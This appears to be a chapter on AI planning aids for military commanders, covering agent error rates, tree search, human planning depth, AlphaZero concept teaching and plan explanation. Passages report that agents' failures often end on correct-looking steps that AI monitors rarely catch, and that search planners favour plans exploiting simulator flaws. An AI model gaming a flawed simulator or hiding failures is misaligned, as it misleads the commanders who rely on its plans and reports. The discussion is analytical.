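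The software that writes a plan may itself work through a long chain of steps. An agent built on a language model might read the order, look up the units' positions, add up the fuel, run a simulation and draft the text. A mistake in an early step can pass into all the later ones.

Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe a wargame at the US Army War College in July 2025. A team asked Donovan, a Scale AI system that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o, for an initial plan. The plan looked sound but ignored resource limits, and the players noticed the flaw only thirty minutes into the game. Wilcox and Metcalf doubt that models with such weaknesses should carry out strings of tasks on their own. They describe their evidence as anecdotal, and GPT-4o dates from 2024.

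Newer models can handle much longer tasks. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) cites a 2025 study by METR, an organisation that times skilled people on tasks and gives the same tasks to AI systems. The leading models in that study completed nearly all tasks that took people under four minutes, but fewer than one in ten of those that took over four hours. METR estimated in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* in May 2026 that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could complete half of the tasks that take people at least 16 hours, which is about the longest duration METR can reliably measure with its current tasks.

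Researchers disagree about whether errors accumulate as they would in a chain of independent steps. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, analysed 10,664 runs and found that success fell geometrically with the number of steps, as it would if every step had the same reliability. On the agent task, the success rate of every model tested fell from near-perfect to almost zero within sixteen steps.

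*Beyond pass@1* (2026) found a less regular pattern in 23,392 runs by ten models. Average success fell from 76% on short tasks to 51% on long ones, then levelled off at 52% on very long ones. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 22% of the long tasks, while the independence formula predicted 33%. For the ten-model average, the formula gives about 34%, well below the actual 51%. The three strongest models still completed at least 79% of the very long tasks. *The Horizon Gap* (August 2026), a survey, treats independent errors as a useful baseline, not a confirmed law. It notes that long runs tend to go either well or badly wrong, much as the plan with the helicopters and drones does in good or bad weather.

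*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents were much more likely to make a mistake right after making one. The researchers collected 2,518 runs by several families of models, including Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini, and had people mark the first mistake in each. In software engineering, an agent's next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. When agents operated a computer through a text terminal, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%.

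If the software figures stayed constant, an agent would have a 54% chance of getting twenty steps in a row right, compared with 37% if the same overall number of mistakes fell at random. Clustering leaves more runs free of mistakes and puts more mistakes in the rest. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that some of the clustering may reflect harder tasks, but it also cites a comparison that controlled for the model and the task. In that comparison, one departure from the normal sequence of tool calls was associated with a 22.7-percentage-point rise in the chance of another at the next call.

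Whether the agents recovered from a first mistake depended on the feedback they received. They still completed the task in 30.5% of the runs that contained a mistake. The rate was 72% in software engineering, where failing tests and error messages expose a fault, but 19% in the terminal tasks, where feedback was poorer. Across both kinds of task, 84% of failed runs ended on a step that looked correct. A commander who reads only the finished plan would be unlikely to spot such a failure.

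A second AI system is not yet a dependable check. Rahman and colleagues asked six leading models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, to find the first mistake in each failed run, and the best model found it in fewer than a third of them. A much smaller model trained for the purpose did better. When it chose the most promising of several attempts at each task, the success rate on one set of terminal tasks rose from 81.8% to 90.2%.

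Planning software can use some of the checks that help software engineers' agents recover from errors. A program can check fuel, distances and timings against the supply tables and the map after each operation, before an error reaches the next one. It can't run a similar test on the enemy's reaction, which the force will discover only in battle.

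## Decision trees too large to inspect

A search planner tries out the enemy's reactions in simulation before the force meets them in battle. Each order allows several enemy replies and each reply allows several new orders, so the possibilities branch into a decision tree. A decision point is a place in the tree where one side has to choose, and a line is one path from the present position to an end point. With b options at each decision point and d decision points along each line (the depth of the tree), the number of lines is:

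N = bᵈ

Twenty options at each of six decision points, three for the task force and three for the enemy, give 20⁶, or 64 million, lines. Someone who read one line a second without sleeping would need about two years to read them all, or about 40 years if there were a seventh decision point.

Real trees are even wider. In TigerClaw, dividing the fourteen ground units among the four bridges is a single decision with 268 million options. A planner has to group these options into a handful of categories before it can search, and the tree leaves out any good plan that falls outside them.

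Checking a recommendation requires reading fewer lines than the whole tree contains. To confirm that a plan achieves at least its stated result, a checker can ignore every order the plan does not use, but must follow all twenty enemy replies at each of the enemy's three decision points, which makes 8,000 lines. To confirm that no other plan does better, the checker needs one good enemy reply to every available order. That makes another 8,000 lines, one of them already read. The 15,999 lines would take about four and a half hours to read. They are enough only if someone has already worked out which lines to read, and only if the score at the end of each line is exact.

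### How a program searches part of the tree

Monte Carlo tree search grows only the part of the tree that looks promising. The original method scores a position by playing it out partly at random. The program repeats four steps (selection, expansion, simulation and backpropagation), and each cycle adds about one position to the tree. A typical search runs 1,000 to 10,000 cycles, according to *Learning to Play* (2026). Even 10,000 cycles would cover at most one in 6,400 of the 64 million lines.

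Suppose a planner has run 100 cycles on three ways of crossing the river in TigerClaw. The figures are invented, and a win means the force takes Lion.

| Option | Visits | Wins | Value estimate | Selection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross by one bridge | 10 | 4 | 40% | 1.08 |
| Cross by two bridges | 60 | 39 | 65% | 0.93 |
| Cross by four bridges | 30 | 15 | 50% | 0.89 |

In the selection step, the program walks down the tree from the present position and follows the option with the highest selection score at each decision point. A common formula for the score, known as UCT, is:

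score = w/v + C × √(ln N / v)

Here w is the option's number of wins, v is its number of visits, N is the total number of visits to the decision point, and C is a constant that the designer sets (1 in the table). The left-hand term is the win rate, and the right-hand term is a bonus that shrinks as the option gets more visits. Crossing by one bridge has the lowest win rate, but it receives the next cycle because the program has tried it only ten times. At the enemy's decision points the program uses the enemy's win rate, so it tends to follow the replies that have hurt the task force most.

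When the program reaches a position with untried options, it adds one of them to the tree (the expansion step). It then estimates how the battle would end from there. The original method does this by playing on to the end with random or simple moves (the simulation step). *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) notes that newer programs often use a neural network's score instead.

Backpropagation carries the result back up the path, adding a visit to every option along it and a win to the task force's options if the force took Lion. If the next cycle failed, crossing by one bridge would have four wins in eleven visits. After three failures in a row, its score would drop below that of crossing by two bridges, and the program would go back to that option. The resulting tree is lopsided, as *Spatial State-Action Features for General Games* (2022) describes, because the program puts most of its effort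 into the branches that have looked best so far.

When time runs out, the program usually recommends the option with the most visits, according to *Generalized Proof-Number Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2025). If crossing by two bridges ends with 8,200 of 10,000 visits, the program used 82% of its cycles on that option, which does not mean it has an 82% chance of being the best. The value estimate is the average result of those cycles. A value of 64% means that the force took Lion in 64% of the simulated endings, given how the program plays both sides. This estimate is unreliable for an option with few visits, because a few lucky endings can raise it.

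The program may have visited the branch containing an enemy reply that would wreck the plan only twice or never. A commander who sees only the value estimate cannot tell whether the plan survived thousands of attempts to defeat it or the search missed its weak point.

A search tree is easier to understand than the weights of a neural network because the computer stores every position and count, and an analyst can open any branch and read it. But if a neural network scores the ends of the branches, the analyst sees those scores without the reasons for them.

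### Why the best line is not the reason

A display of the recommended line shows the commander what the planner expects to happen. Reconnaissance finds the enemy, the armour crosses by two bridges, aviation destroys the guns and the force takes Lion. The display does not show why using two bridges is better than using four.

A planner may reject a plan because of a single enemy reply. Suppose that when the force spreads over four bridges, the enemy's artillery concentrates on one crossing after another, and no column is strong enough to go on alone. This sequence appears only in the rejected branch of the tree. If the commander has just learned that the enemy's guns are nearly out of ammunition, the objection to four bridges disappears, and the rejected plan may now be the better one. But a commander who sees only the recommended line has no reason to connect this news with the choice of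 bridges.

Researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere had to examine rejected lines of play when they tried to explain the moves of AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess by playing against itself. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) give three possible explanations for preferring one line to another. The preferred line may contain more of something useful, such as active pieces. It may avoid something harmful, such as the loss of a piece, in which case the reason is visible only in the rejected line. Or the two lines may be about equally good and the choice arbitrary.

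A commander would most want to know when a choice is arbitrary. If two bridges have a value of 64% and four have 63%, with similar numbers of visits, the search gives no reason to prefer either group, and the commander can decide based on factors the planner never considered. Schut and colleagues used this test to discard uninformative pairs of lines.

Showing why an alternative action failed is easy when a single enemy response defeats it whatever the task force does next. Usually the enemy needs a different response to each follow-up, so the full explanation is itself a tree. Software that answers an operator's questions about a search tree therefore has to leave out most of that explanation.

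### How far ahead people plan

People differ from search programs less in how far ahead they look than in how many moves they consider. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) studied a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a board of four rows and nine columns, and the first to get four in a row wins. The game has about 12 million billion unfinished positions. The researchers fitted a computer model to each player's moves. The model looks ahead along the most promising branches, drops weak ones and sometimes overlooks a feature of the board. It predicted about 41% of 40 players' moves that were not used in the fitting, far more than chance. It also predicted, less exactly, how long the players thought and where they looked.

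The model matched people's choices best when it looked four to six moves ahead, counting both players' moves. Thirty people who played five sessions in the laboratory planned about a quarter of a move deeper with each session. Planning depth also rose with practice among 1,000 users of a mobile version of the game. The laboratory players gained 90 points on the Elo scale of playing strength, of which van Opheusden and colleagues attribute 36 to planning further ahead and 46 to overlooking less.

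In another experiment, 30 people had five, ten or twenty seconds for each move. Those with more time planned further ahead but did not play better, apparently because they also overlooked more. A commander with an extra hour may likewise look further ahead without choosing a better plan.

The figure of four to six moves is probably too high. It is higher than players reported and earlier studies found, and it falls if the model stops searching once its choice is unlikely to change. The later moves are also vaguer than the early ones. Other experiments define depth differently, so their numbers are hard to compare. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, for instance, defines depth as the number of gems a person plans to collect next on a grid.

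People look less far ahead in games that are new to them. Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, asked 238 people to judge how 121 board games would turn out for the first player, from the rules and a picture of the empty board. A model that looks one move ahead and imagines about six quick games accounted for 81% of the variation in the average judgements, about as much as any model could given the noise in the answers. A model that searches about five moves deep accounted for 65%, and Monte Carlo tree search for 60%. The one-move model evaluates almost 10,000 times fewer positions than Monte Carlo tree search, yet people's judgements followed the mathematically correct values reasonably well in the 78 games where the researchers could calculate them. Every battle is partly new, even to an experienced officer, so commanders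 may also look less far ahead.

People also stop following a branch when something bad happens in it. In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) had 46 volunteers press one of two buttons to move between six boxes on a screen, gaining or losing points at each move. Runs of two to eight choices produced trees of 4 to 256 sequences. One kind of move lost 70, 100 or 140 points, depending on the group, but could lead to a gain of 140. The volunteers tended to stop evaluating a sequence at the large loss and so missed the gain that could follow. They did so just as readily in the groups where it cost them money. For 40 of the 46, the estimated chance of stopping was higher after a large loss than after other moves. The effect remained after allowing for people's general dislike of losses. *A comparison of ‘pruning’ during multi-step planning in depressed and healthy individuals*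 replicated the effect and found no difference between depressed and healthy participants.

Volunteers could accept a large loss when it came early in a short sequence, but they avoided the same loss deeper in a longer one. Human planners therefore tend to drop a plan that gives up a position at the fourth step to win the battle at the sixth, because they stop considering it before they reach the win. A search program does not have this tendency and may well recommend the plan.

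The commander might still be right to refuse. A planner that scores a dead unit as a loss of ten points will accept sacrifices that a commander should not, because soldiers are not interchangeable as points are. An officer who rejects such a plan could be making the volunteers' mistake or correcting the planner's. To tell which, somebody has to examine what the plan gains as well as what it loses, and how the score weighs the two.

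### Move 37

The best-known case of a program making a choice no expert expected comes from Go, a board game with far more possible positions than chess. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the South Korean champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo combined Monte Carlo tree search with two neural networks. Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player* explains that one network narrowed the moves to consider and the other predicted the probability of winning from a position. DeepMind first trained the program on thousands of expert games, then had it play against versions of itself.

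AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game surprised both Lee and the commentators. According to a quotation published by Google Arts & Culture, AlphaGo calculated a one in ten thousand chance that a human player would select it. A network trained on human games can make such a prediction, but the figure does not measure how good the move was. AlphaGo played the move because its search favoured it over the ones people would have chosen.

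AlphaGo won the game and the match, four games to one. Schut and colleagues treat move 37 as a prominent example of knowledge that a machine had and people lacked. Winning one game does not prove that a particular move was good, but players have been able to analyse the position ever since because the rules of Go have not changed.

A planner could make the same kind of recommendation to a commander and show that hardly any officer would choose it. It would show the same thing for a brilliant plan as for one that exploits a fault in the software. The commander would have to decide before the battle and could not spend years afterwards studying the position with the same forces in the same places.

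### Teaching grandmasters what a search had found

Nobody can follow 10,000 cycles of a search in their head, but people might still learn the ideas that make the search succeed. Schut and colleagues tested this with AlphaZero, which learned chess without seeing any human games. They defined a concept as a unit of knowledge that can help someone solve a task, and looked for concepts in the layers of AlphaZero's network, which represent each chess position as a long list of numbers.

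They began with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move. Anything that separated two such strong versions had to be an advanced idea. From a position of this kind, the search produced a chosen line and several rejected ones. At every step of each line, the researchers recorded the network's internal numbers. They then looked for a set of weights, v, that gave the chosen line at least as high a total as the rejected line at each step. In symbols, z⁺ₜ stands for the internal numbers at step t of the chosen line and z⁻ₜ for those of a rejected line:

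minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Keeping it small forces most weights to zero, so the concept depends on as few of them as possible. Where the program seemed to choose a line because it avoided something, the researchers reversed the inequality. They also compared the chosen line with rejected lines that split off one or two moves later, which made an accidental fit less likely.

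Most of the results were useless or already familiar, so the researchers applied two filters. To test whether a concept was teachable, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the full program on fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained this student on some of those positions and tested it on others. The concept passed if the student improved more than one trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts. For the remaining concepts, fifty rounds of training on a small set of examples brought the student to a level that would otherwise have taken 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of self-play.

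The novelty filter compared 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games with the same number from grandmasters' games. In one late layer of the network, AlphaZero's positions varied along 8,269 independent directions and the human ones along 7,857, which hinted that AlphaZero's games contained something the human games lacked. The researchers kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from AlphaZero's directions than from the human ones. This removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first filter. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates passed both filters.

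Four of the world's best players then took part. An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), thanks Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each grandmaster studied three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept at each stage. They first solved puzzles without help, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines, and finally solved new puzzles that illustrated the same concepts. Nobody named or described the concepts for them. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

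| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 (25%) to 24 out of 51 (47%). Their scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two.

In one of the puzzles, a grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it to a square where Black could chase it away with a pawn, and only then to the grandmaster's square. The detour draws the pawn forward and exposes Black's king, though it looks like a wasted move. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for two lesser pieces and have the better position, but the same sacrifice loses if the pawn has not advanced. A grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two of four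 afterwards.

The players did not learn another concept, which involved gaining space while a pawn down. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson but rejected the right move in a later puzzle because the opponent could try to keep the extra pawn. The players also often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments on the last set of puzzles but then played a different one.

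The test is very small. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but 13 results that include three ties and two declines imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain still looks larger than chance, but the evidence is weaker than the paper suggests. The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters who practised on ordinary puzzles, so some of the improvement may have come from learning to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues raise that possibility and call the result a proof of concept.

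Even so, the study is good evidence that people can learn from a search too large for them to follow. The grandmasters studied a few of its results without retracing it, recognised some of what the results had in common, and applied this to positions they had not seen. A headquarters might do something similar in peacetime, when officers have time to study what an AI planner repeatedly recommends and why the alternatives fail.

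The study cannot show how much of a machine's skill people could learn this way. The researchers discarded nearly all their candidates before any human saw them. The players who learned from the rest were among the strongest alive, and they still missed more than half the puzzles afterward. An average staff officer might need many more examples.

Learning a concept also does not tell a commander whether today's recommendation is sound. A grandmaster who has learned to draw a pawn forward with a sacrifice still has to calculate whether it works in the current position.

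### From the chessboard to the battlefield

Chess has exact rules, so AlphaZero's search can compute which position follows each move, and the result of a finished game is certain. Schut and colleagues chose chess partly because results there are easier to check than results at the frontiers of science or medicine. Van Opheusden and colleagues also limit their model of human planning to two-player games without chance. A battle has chance, hidden forces and allies, and a planning program can get the rules only from a simulator that people wrote.

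The search depends on that simulator at every step, and the simulator's errors compound. At 95% accuracy per step, a line six steps deep matches reality throughout only 74% of the time. Looking further ahead reveals more of what might happen, but each additional step is less reliable than the one before. The search also starts from the staff's estimate of the enemy's positions, so if a tank battalion is somewhere else, every line the planner explores starts from the wrong situation.

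Choosing the best of many imperfect estimates adds a further error, which decision analysts call the optimiser's curse. If twenty plans would each succeed half the time, and a simulator's estimate for each is off by a random amount, typically about ten percentage points, the plan with the highest estimate will appear to succeed about 69% of the time. This happens because the search selects the largest overestimate. With 1,000 such plans, the winner would appear to succeed 82% of the time, but it would still succeed only half the time.

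Searching is still worthwhile when the plans really differ. If their true success rates are spread around 50% as widely as the simulator's errors, the highest-scoring of twenty plans will on average score 76% and have a true success rate of 63%. The commander would be wrong to count on 76%, but 63% is still much better than the 50% expected from a plan picked at random. Officers who wargame three equally good plans by hand, with the same errors, would overrate their favourite by about eight points, and they might never think of the best of the twenty.

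A search planner can exploit systematic errors in its simulator. Suppose a programmer forgot to let the enemy's artillery fire at vehicles on a bridge. No staff would park a company there, because every officer knows how exposed it would be, but in the simulator the bridge is the safest place on the map. Plans that leave units on it score well, so the search visits them more often, and a longer search favors them more strongly. The TigerClaw simulation has a milder weakness of this kind, since nearly all the enemy units hold fixed positions. A search planner could learn to approach from wherever those units cannot reach, and its plan would fail as soon as a real enemy moved.

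The chess study's filters for teachable and new ideas would not catch such a plan, because parking on the bridge is easy to teach and never appears in the records of human commanders. A new idea that keeps winning in chess must be a good one, because the rules decide who wins, but a plan that keeps winning on a battlefield simulator may only be exploiting a flaw in the simulator. Officers who studied the planner's recommendations in peacetime could learn such plans along with sound ones, and exercises run on the same software would reward them for it.

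The simulated opponent also causes problems. The earlier version of the chess paper points out that AlphaZero assumes an opponent who plays as well as it does and has the same information, and that it values a slow win as much as a quick one. Human players take account of an opponent's tiredness and try to finish while they are ahead. A battle planner built like AlphaZero might reject a quick attack that would succeed against a confused enemy, or recommend a slow one that would run out of fuel. Assuming a weak enemy is more dangerous, because the search will then find plans that work only against a weak enemy. The paper also cites research suggesting that programs like AlphaZero can be vulnerable to small changes in a position made to mislead them.

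A headquarters can look for these faults without reading the tree. Running the recommended plan through fresh simulations removes the part of the forecast that came from lucky runs, but it does not correct the simulator's mistakes. A second simulator, written by other people, exposes more of those mistakes if it uses different data and assumptions. The staff can also change one assumption at a time and repeat the whole search. If the planner still recommends two bridges when the enemy's guns reach 20% further, when enemy units leave their posts and when one bridge is down, the recommendation does not depend on any one of those details. If it switches to another plan as soon as the guns can hit the bridges, the staff knows to check its assumption about the guns' range before anyone crosses.

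## What counts as an explanation of a plan

An explanation of a plan is information about why the system recommended that plan and not another. A staff can learn some of this indirectly by changing an assumption and repeating the search. If the system no longer recommends the plan when enemy guns have a longer range, the staff learns that the choice depended on the range it had assumed.

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) surveys more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, and defines an explanation as the answer to a why-question. In Miller's account, explaining a decision involves finding its causes, selecting the few that matter to the person asking, and communicating them to that person. Miller does not count a printed chain of causes as an explanation in itself, because most users could not interpret it. By that standard, giving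 a commander the planner's whole search tree explains very little.

### Explanation and its neighbours

Transparency means people can inspect how a system works, including its code, weights, data or search tree. A fully transparent search planner can still leave the commander with 64 million lines to read, while software whose code a company keeps secret may give the commander a good reason for choosing one road over another.

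Interpretability, in the definition Miller adopts, is the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision. Observers can gain that understanding from an explanation after the fact, or designers can make the system's decisions easier to understand from the start. *AI-Driven Course of Action Generation Using Neuro-symbolic Methods* (Harradon, Golan and colleagues, 2024) takes the second approach with a military planner that learns by reinforcement. The planner uses a small, purpose-built language of meaningful actions, which reduces the number of options and lets people interpret the resulting courses of action. Paterakis and colleagues link interpretability to how a model reached its decision and explainability to why, while Miller treats the two words as synonyms.

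Traceability is the ability to reconstruct which data, model version and settings produced an output, and who approved it. The Pentagon made it one of its five ethical principles for AI in 2020. An investigator needs this record after a failed attack, especially if the supplier has since changed the model. The record is less useful before the attack, because it can list 300 input files without showing which ones determined the route. But once an explanation cites a fact, the commander can use the log to check how old that fact is.

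A confidence score indicates how sure the system is, and the radio model in the earlier example stayed 90% sure of every decoy. The score may not even be the number that the system used to make its choice. *Towards Explaining Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Using Its Enhancements* (Kowalski, Winands and colleagues, 2025) presents software that describes a search program's moves in words. In a game of Gomoku, where players try to get five pieces in a row, the program chose a move with an estimated 55% chance of winning although it had higher estimates for 95 other moves. The generated text attributed the choice to a second statistic, based on how simulated games ended when somebody played the move at any later point. The choice would have made no sense to an opponent who saw only the win estimates.

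People find a bare score unhelpful. In both user studies in *U-Define* (2026), a paper on plans drafted by language models, users wanted explanations that referred to the rules they had set. The paper recommends that software list the rules a plan breaks, suggest repairs, and leave out simple quality ratings.

A justification gives reasons why a decision is good, but it may not describe how the decision was made. COA-GPT, for example, attaches a justification to each of its plans. A commander can still use such a justification to look for weak points in the plan.

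### Why this and not that

Miller's main finding is that people who ask why something happened mostly want to know why it happened instead of something else, usually something they expected. He calls the event the fact and the alternative the foil. In his example, Elizabeth opens a door. "Because she was hot" explains why she didn't leave the door closed, but not why she opened it instead of turning on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain either choice.

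A commander who asks why the armour is using two bridges to cross a river might have expected one bridge, four bridges, or a day's delay. Each alternative needs a different answer. The reasons could be, respectively, that one bridge takes too long, that four columns would each be too weak, and that the enemy's reserves arrive tomorrow. People often leave the alternative unspoken, and software that cannot tell which one the commander has in mind will probably give the wrong reason.

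People also almost never expect an explanation to give the complete cause of an event. They settle on one or two causes out of what may be an endless number. Naming the foil makes these causes easier to select. Mentioning the six legs is enough to explain why a program labelled a picture "beetle" and not "spider", but a full explanation of the label would also have to cover the eyes and wings.

Miller adds that reasons based on probabilities satisfy people less than reasons based on causes. A commander who asks why the system recommends the TigerClaw crossing would therefore need a cause, such as the doubtful state of the bridge, along with the displayed 52% chance. The cause is also more useful because the commander can see from it which news should change the decision.

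Philosophers disagree about whether all causal explanations are contrastive. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) cites David-Hillel Ruben, who doubts that they are and thinks that older theories can handle those that are. Miller cites two philosophers who hold that people ask plain why-questions out of curiosity, to see how a fact fits into the world, and contrastive ones when something surprises them. A commander with an attack to approve by nightfall mostly asks contrastive questions, because something in the plan is surprising.

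The best direct evidence about plans comes from *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, 2021). The researchers showed 15 people videos of three automatically generated plans and collected 168 questions, of which 157 were "why" questions, six were "what" questions and five were "how" questions. They classed 151 of the 168 (90%) as contrastive questions about a specific decision in the plan.

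That share depends on a generous classification. The largest group, 75 questions, asked why an action was used in the plan "rather than not being used", and any question about an action fits that form. Miller reports the philosopher Peter Lipton's argument that asking "why this rather than not this" amounts to asking for all the causes. The contrast may therefore have done little to narrow the answer for nearly half the questions. The participants also knew the planning problem well. Krarup and colleagues mention a drilling project where users first asked about the planning model as a whole and turned to particular actions only after they had come to trust it. Staff at a headquarters with a new planning system would probably go through the same stages.

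### Forcing the alternative

The most direct way to answer a contrastive question is to have the planner produce the alternative plan. Krarup and colleagues built a service that does this in six steps, using existing planning software.

1. The user picks a question about the plan, such as "Why does the armour not use the northern bridge?"
2. The service turns the question into a constraint and adds it to a copy of the planning problem. Here, some armour must use the northern bridge.
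3. The original planner solves the restricted problem.
4. A separate program checks that the new plan is valid under the original rules.
5. The screen shows both plans side by side, with their costs, and highlights the actions that the planner added, removed or rescheduled.
6. The user accepts the answer or asks another question, starting from the original problem or from any restricted version.

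One of their examples has two warehouse robots, Tom and Jerry. Tom prepares a shelf eight minutes into the plan, long before Jerry needs it, and a user might ask why Tom doesn't do it at least eight minutes later. With that constraint, the planner produces a schedule in which Tom is in the way when Jerry arrives with the pallet, and the delivery finishes seven and a half minutes later. When a question requires Jerry to deliver a particular pallet within a specific two-minute window, the planner finds no plan. That result also answers the question, although it doesn't show the user which limit is responsible.

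Answering each question requires a new search. No known method is fast on every planning problem that involves durations, and if the problems also involve quantities such as fuel, no program can solve them all. Adding a constraint can make a problem harder. A commander who asks five questions may therefore wait longer for the answers than for the plan.

The comparison can also mislead. The planner may satisfy the constraint pointlessly, by sending one vehicle over the northern bridge and straight back. Krarup and colleagues intend to prevent this in later work. A search planner may also have run 8,200 search cycles on the plan it recommends. The alternative needs a search of similar length, or it will look bad partly because the planner searched it less.

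Most importantly, the method gives the commander two plans without explaining why they differ. Miller criticises much software for this, because a contrastive answer would give only the cause of the difference. In the robot example, a user can spot the blocked aisle, but when two courses of action differ in forty orders, the commander may see that one is worse without seeing why.

The approach also assumes that the user and the planner agree on the starting situation, the goal and what each action does, so it won't help when the commander and the planner are working from different facts. Krarup and colleagues apply it to disagreements over constraints and preferences.

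### When the commander lacks a fact

Suppose a relief convoy has to bring water to a flooded town. Three roads of 40, 55 and 70 km lead there, and each loaded truck weighs 26 tonnes. The planner recommends the 70 km road. The commander's map shows nothing wrong with the 40 km road, so the recommendation looks like a mistake.

The planner's data differ from the commander's picture in four ways. An inspector put a 20-tonne limit on the bridge on the short road after the flood. The middle road, which the commander believes is under water, reopened this morning. It also has a tunnel that is too low for the trucks. The town's fuel depot has moved to another street.

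The explanation is that the bridge has a 20-tonne limit. This rules out the short road, and since the commander believes the middle one is flooded, they can work out without help that they should take the long road. Stating the other three facts would only take up time.

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, call this approach model reconciliation. A model here is everything that somebody believes about the planning problem, meaning the situation, the goal, and the requirements and effects of each action. Let C(π, M) be the cost of plan π under model M, and let C*(M) be the cost of the best plan under that model. The recommended plan is best under the planner's model but not under the commander's:

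C(π, M_planner) = C*(M_planner), but C(π, M_commander) > C*(M_commander)

An explanation is a set of corrections to the commander's model, all consistent with the planner's, that makes the plan the best one there as well. If M′ is the corrected model, then:

C(π, M′) = C*(M′)

To find the smallest such set, the software starts from the commander's model and checks whether the plan is the best in it. If not, it tries every single correction, then every pair, and so on until the plan comes out best. The convoy example takes at most five checks, one without corrections and one for each of the four differences. The user does not have to name a foil because, as *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) points out, the foil can be any plan in the user's model. Telling the commander about the bridge limit therefore explains the plan whichever road the commander had in mind.

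A minimal explanation can stop working when the user learns more. When the commander hears that the middle road has reopened, the 70 km route looks wrong again, because the commander still doesn't know about the low tunnel. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore define a stricter kind of explanation that remains valid whatever other true facts the user learns later. For the convoy, it contains both the bridge limit and the low tunnel. It takes longer to read, but the commander won't have to ask the same question again.

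The search gets much slower as differences are added, because ten differences can combine in 1,024 ways and the software has to find the best plan for each combination it checks. In four test problems about stacking blocks, finding the smallest explanation took 2 to 19 seconds with three differences and 48 seconds to almost two hours with ten. The smallest explanation contained only one or two of ten differences in problems about planetary rovers, but four or five of five in logistics problems, which most resemble the convoy. The researchers created the differences by deleting parts of the model at random, so real misunderstandings might be easier or harder to resolve.

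A more basic difficulty is that the software needs to know what the commander believes. Chakraborti and colleagues assume that it has the user's model in the same format as its own, and that the user can find the best plan as well as a computer can. Neither assumption holds in a headquarters, though a headquarters could approximate the user's model by comparing the planner's data with the map and reports that the commander last saw. There may also be more than one smallest explanation. If a landslide had also blocked the short road, either the landslide or the bridge limit would be a sufficient explanation. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) cites a study in which users valued such equivalent explanations differently.

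People do seem to explain plans this way. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018), in a follow-up study also called *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, asked volunteers to explain a route to a teammate whose map showed the wrong obstacles. Twelve only had to convince the teammate that the route was correct and the best available, and most of their explanations listed every difference between the maps. Ten others had to use as little information as they could, and most of their explanations gave only the smallest set of differences that was enough. Many participants doubted that correcting the map was enough, and some added comparisons of cost.

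In the second experiment, 27 people played the commander of a search-and-rescue robot. Their maps predated the disaster, while the robot's map showed where rubble now blocked the way. For each of twelve maps, they had to judge whether the robot's route was the best one. They earned 50 points for a correct judgement and lost 20 for a wrong one and five for requesting an explanation. Those who asked for an explanation overwhelmingly judged correctly. The reported results do not compare them with people who judged the same routes without one, so the study shows that people can use such explanations but not how much the explanations help.

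The participants also asked for explanations in about a third of cases where the route was already the best one on their own maps. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute this to the scoring, which rewarded caution, and to the effort of checking a route by eye. A planner could try to avoid explanations by always recommending what the user expects. In this study, those plans needed no corrections to the user's map but had a cost of 16, while the robot's best plans had an average cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 corrections.

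For the convoy, the greatest benefit of the one-fact explanation is that the commander can check it. The commander can call the engineers and ask whether the weight limit still stands. If they reinforced the bridge last night, the planner's model needs correcting rather than the commander's, a case Chakraborti and colleagues leave to further dialogue. The commander might also ask what the trucks weigh half full. At 18 tonnes, they could use the short road in two trips. A commander who saw only "recommended route: 70 km" might never have thought of that plan.

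### Splitting a score into its goals

The commander and the planner can agree on every fact and still prefer different plans, because they value the results differently. Splitting the score shows where. Suppose a planner gives ten points for each unit that crosses the river and takes away ten for each unit lost, as the TigerClaw simulation did. It prefers plan A to plan B in this invented case:

| Goal | Plan A | Plan B | Difference |
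|---|---|---|---|
| Units across the river | 13 units, +130 | 8 units, +80 | +50 |
| Units lost | 8 units, −80 | 4 units, −40 | −40 |
| Total | 50 | 40 | +10 |

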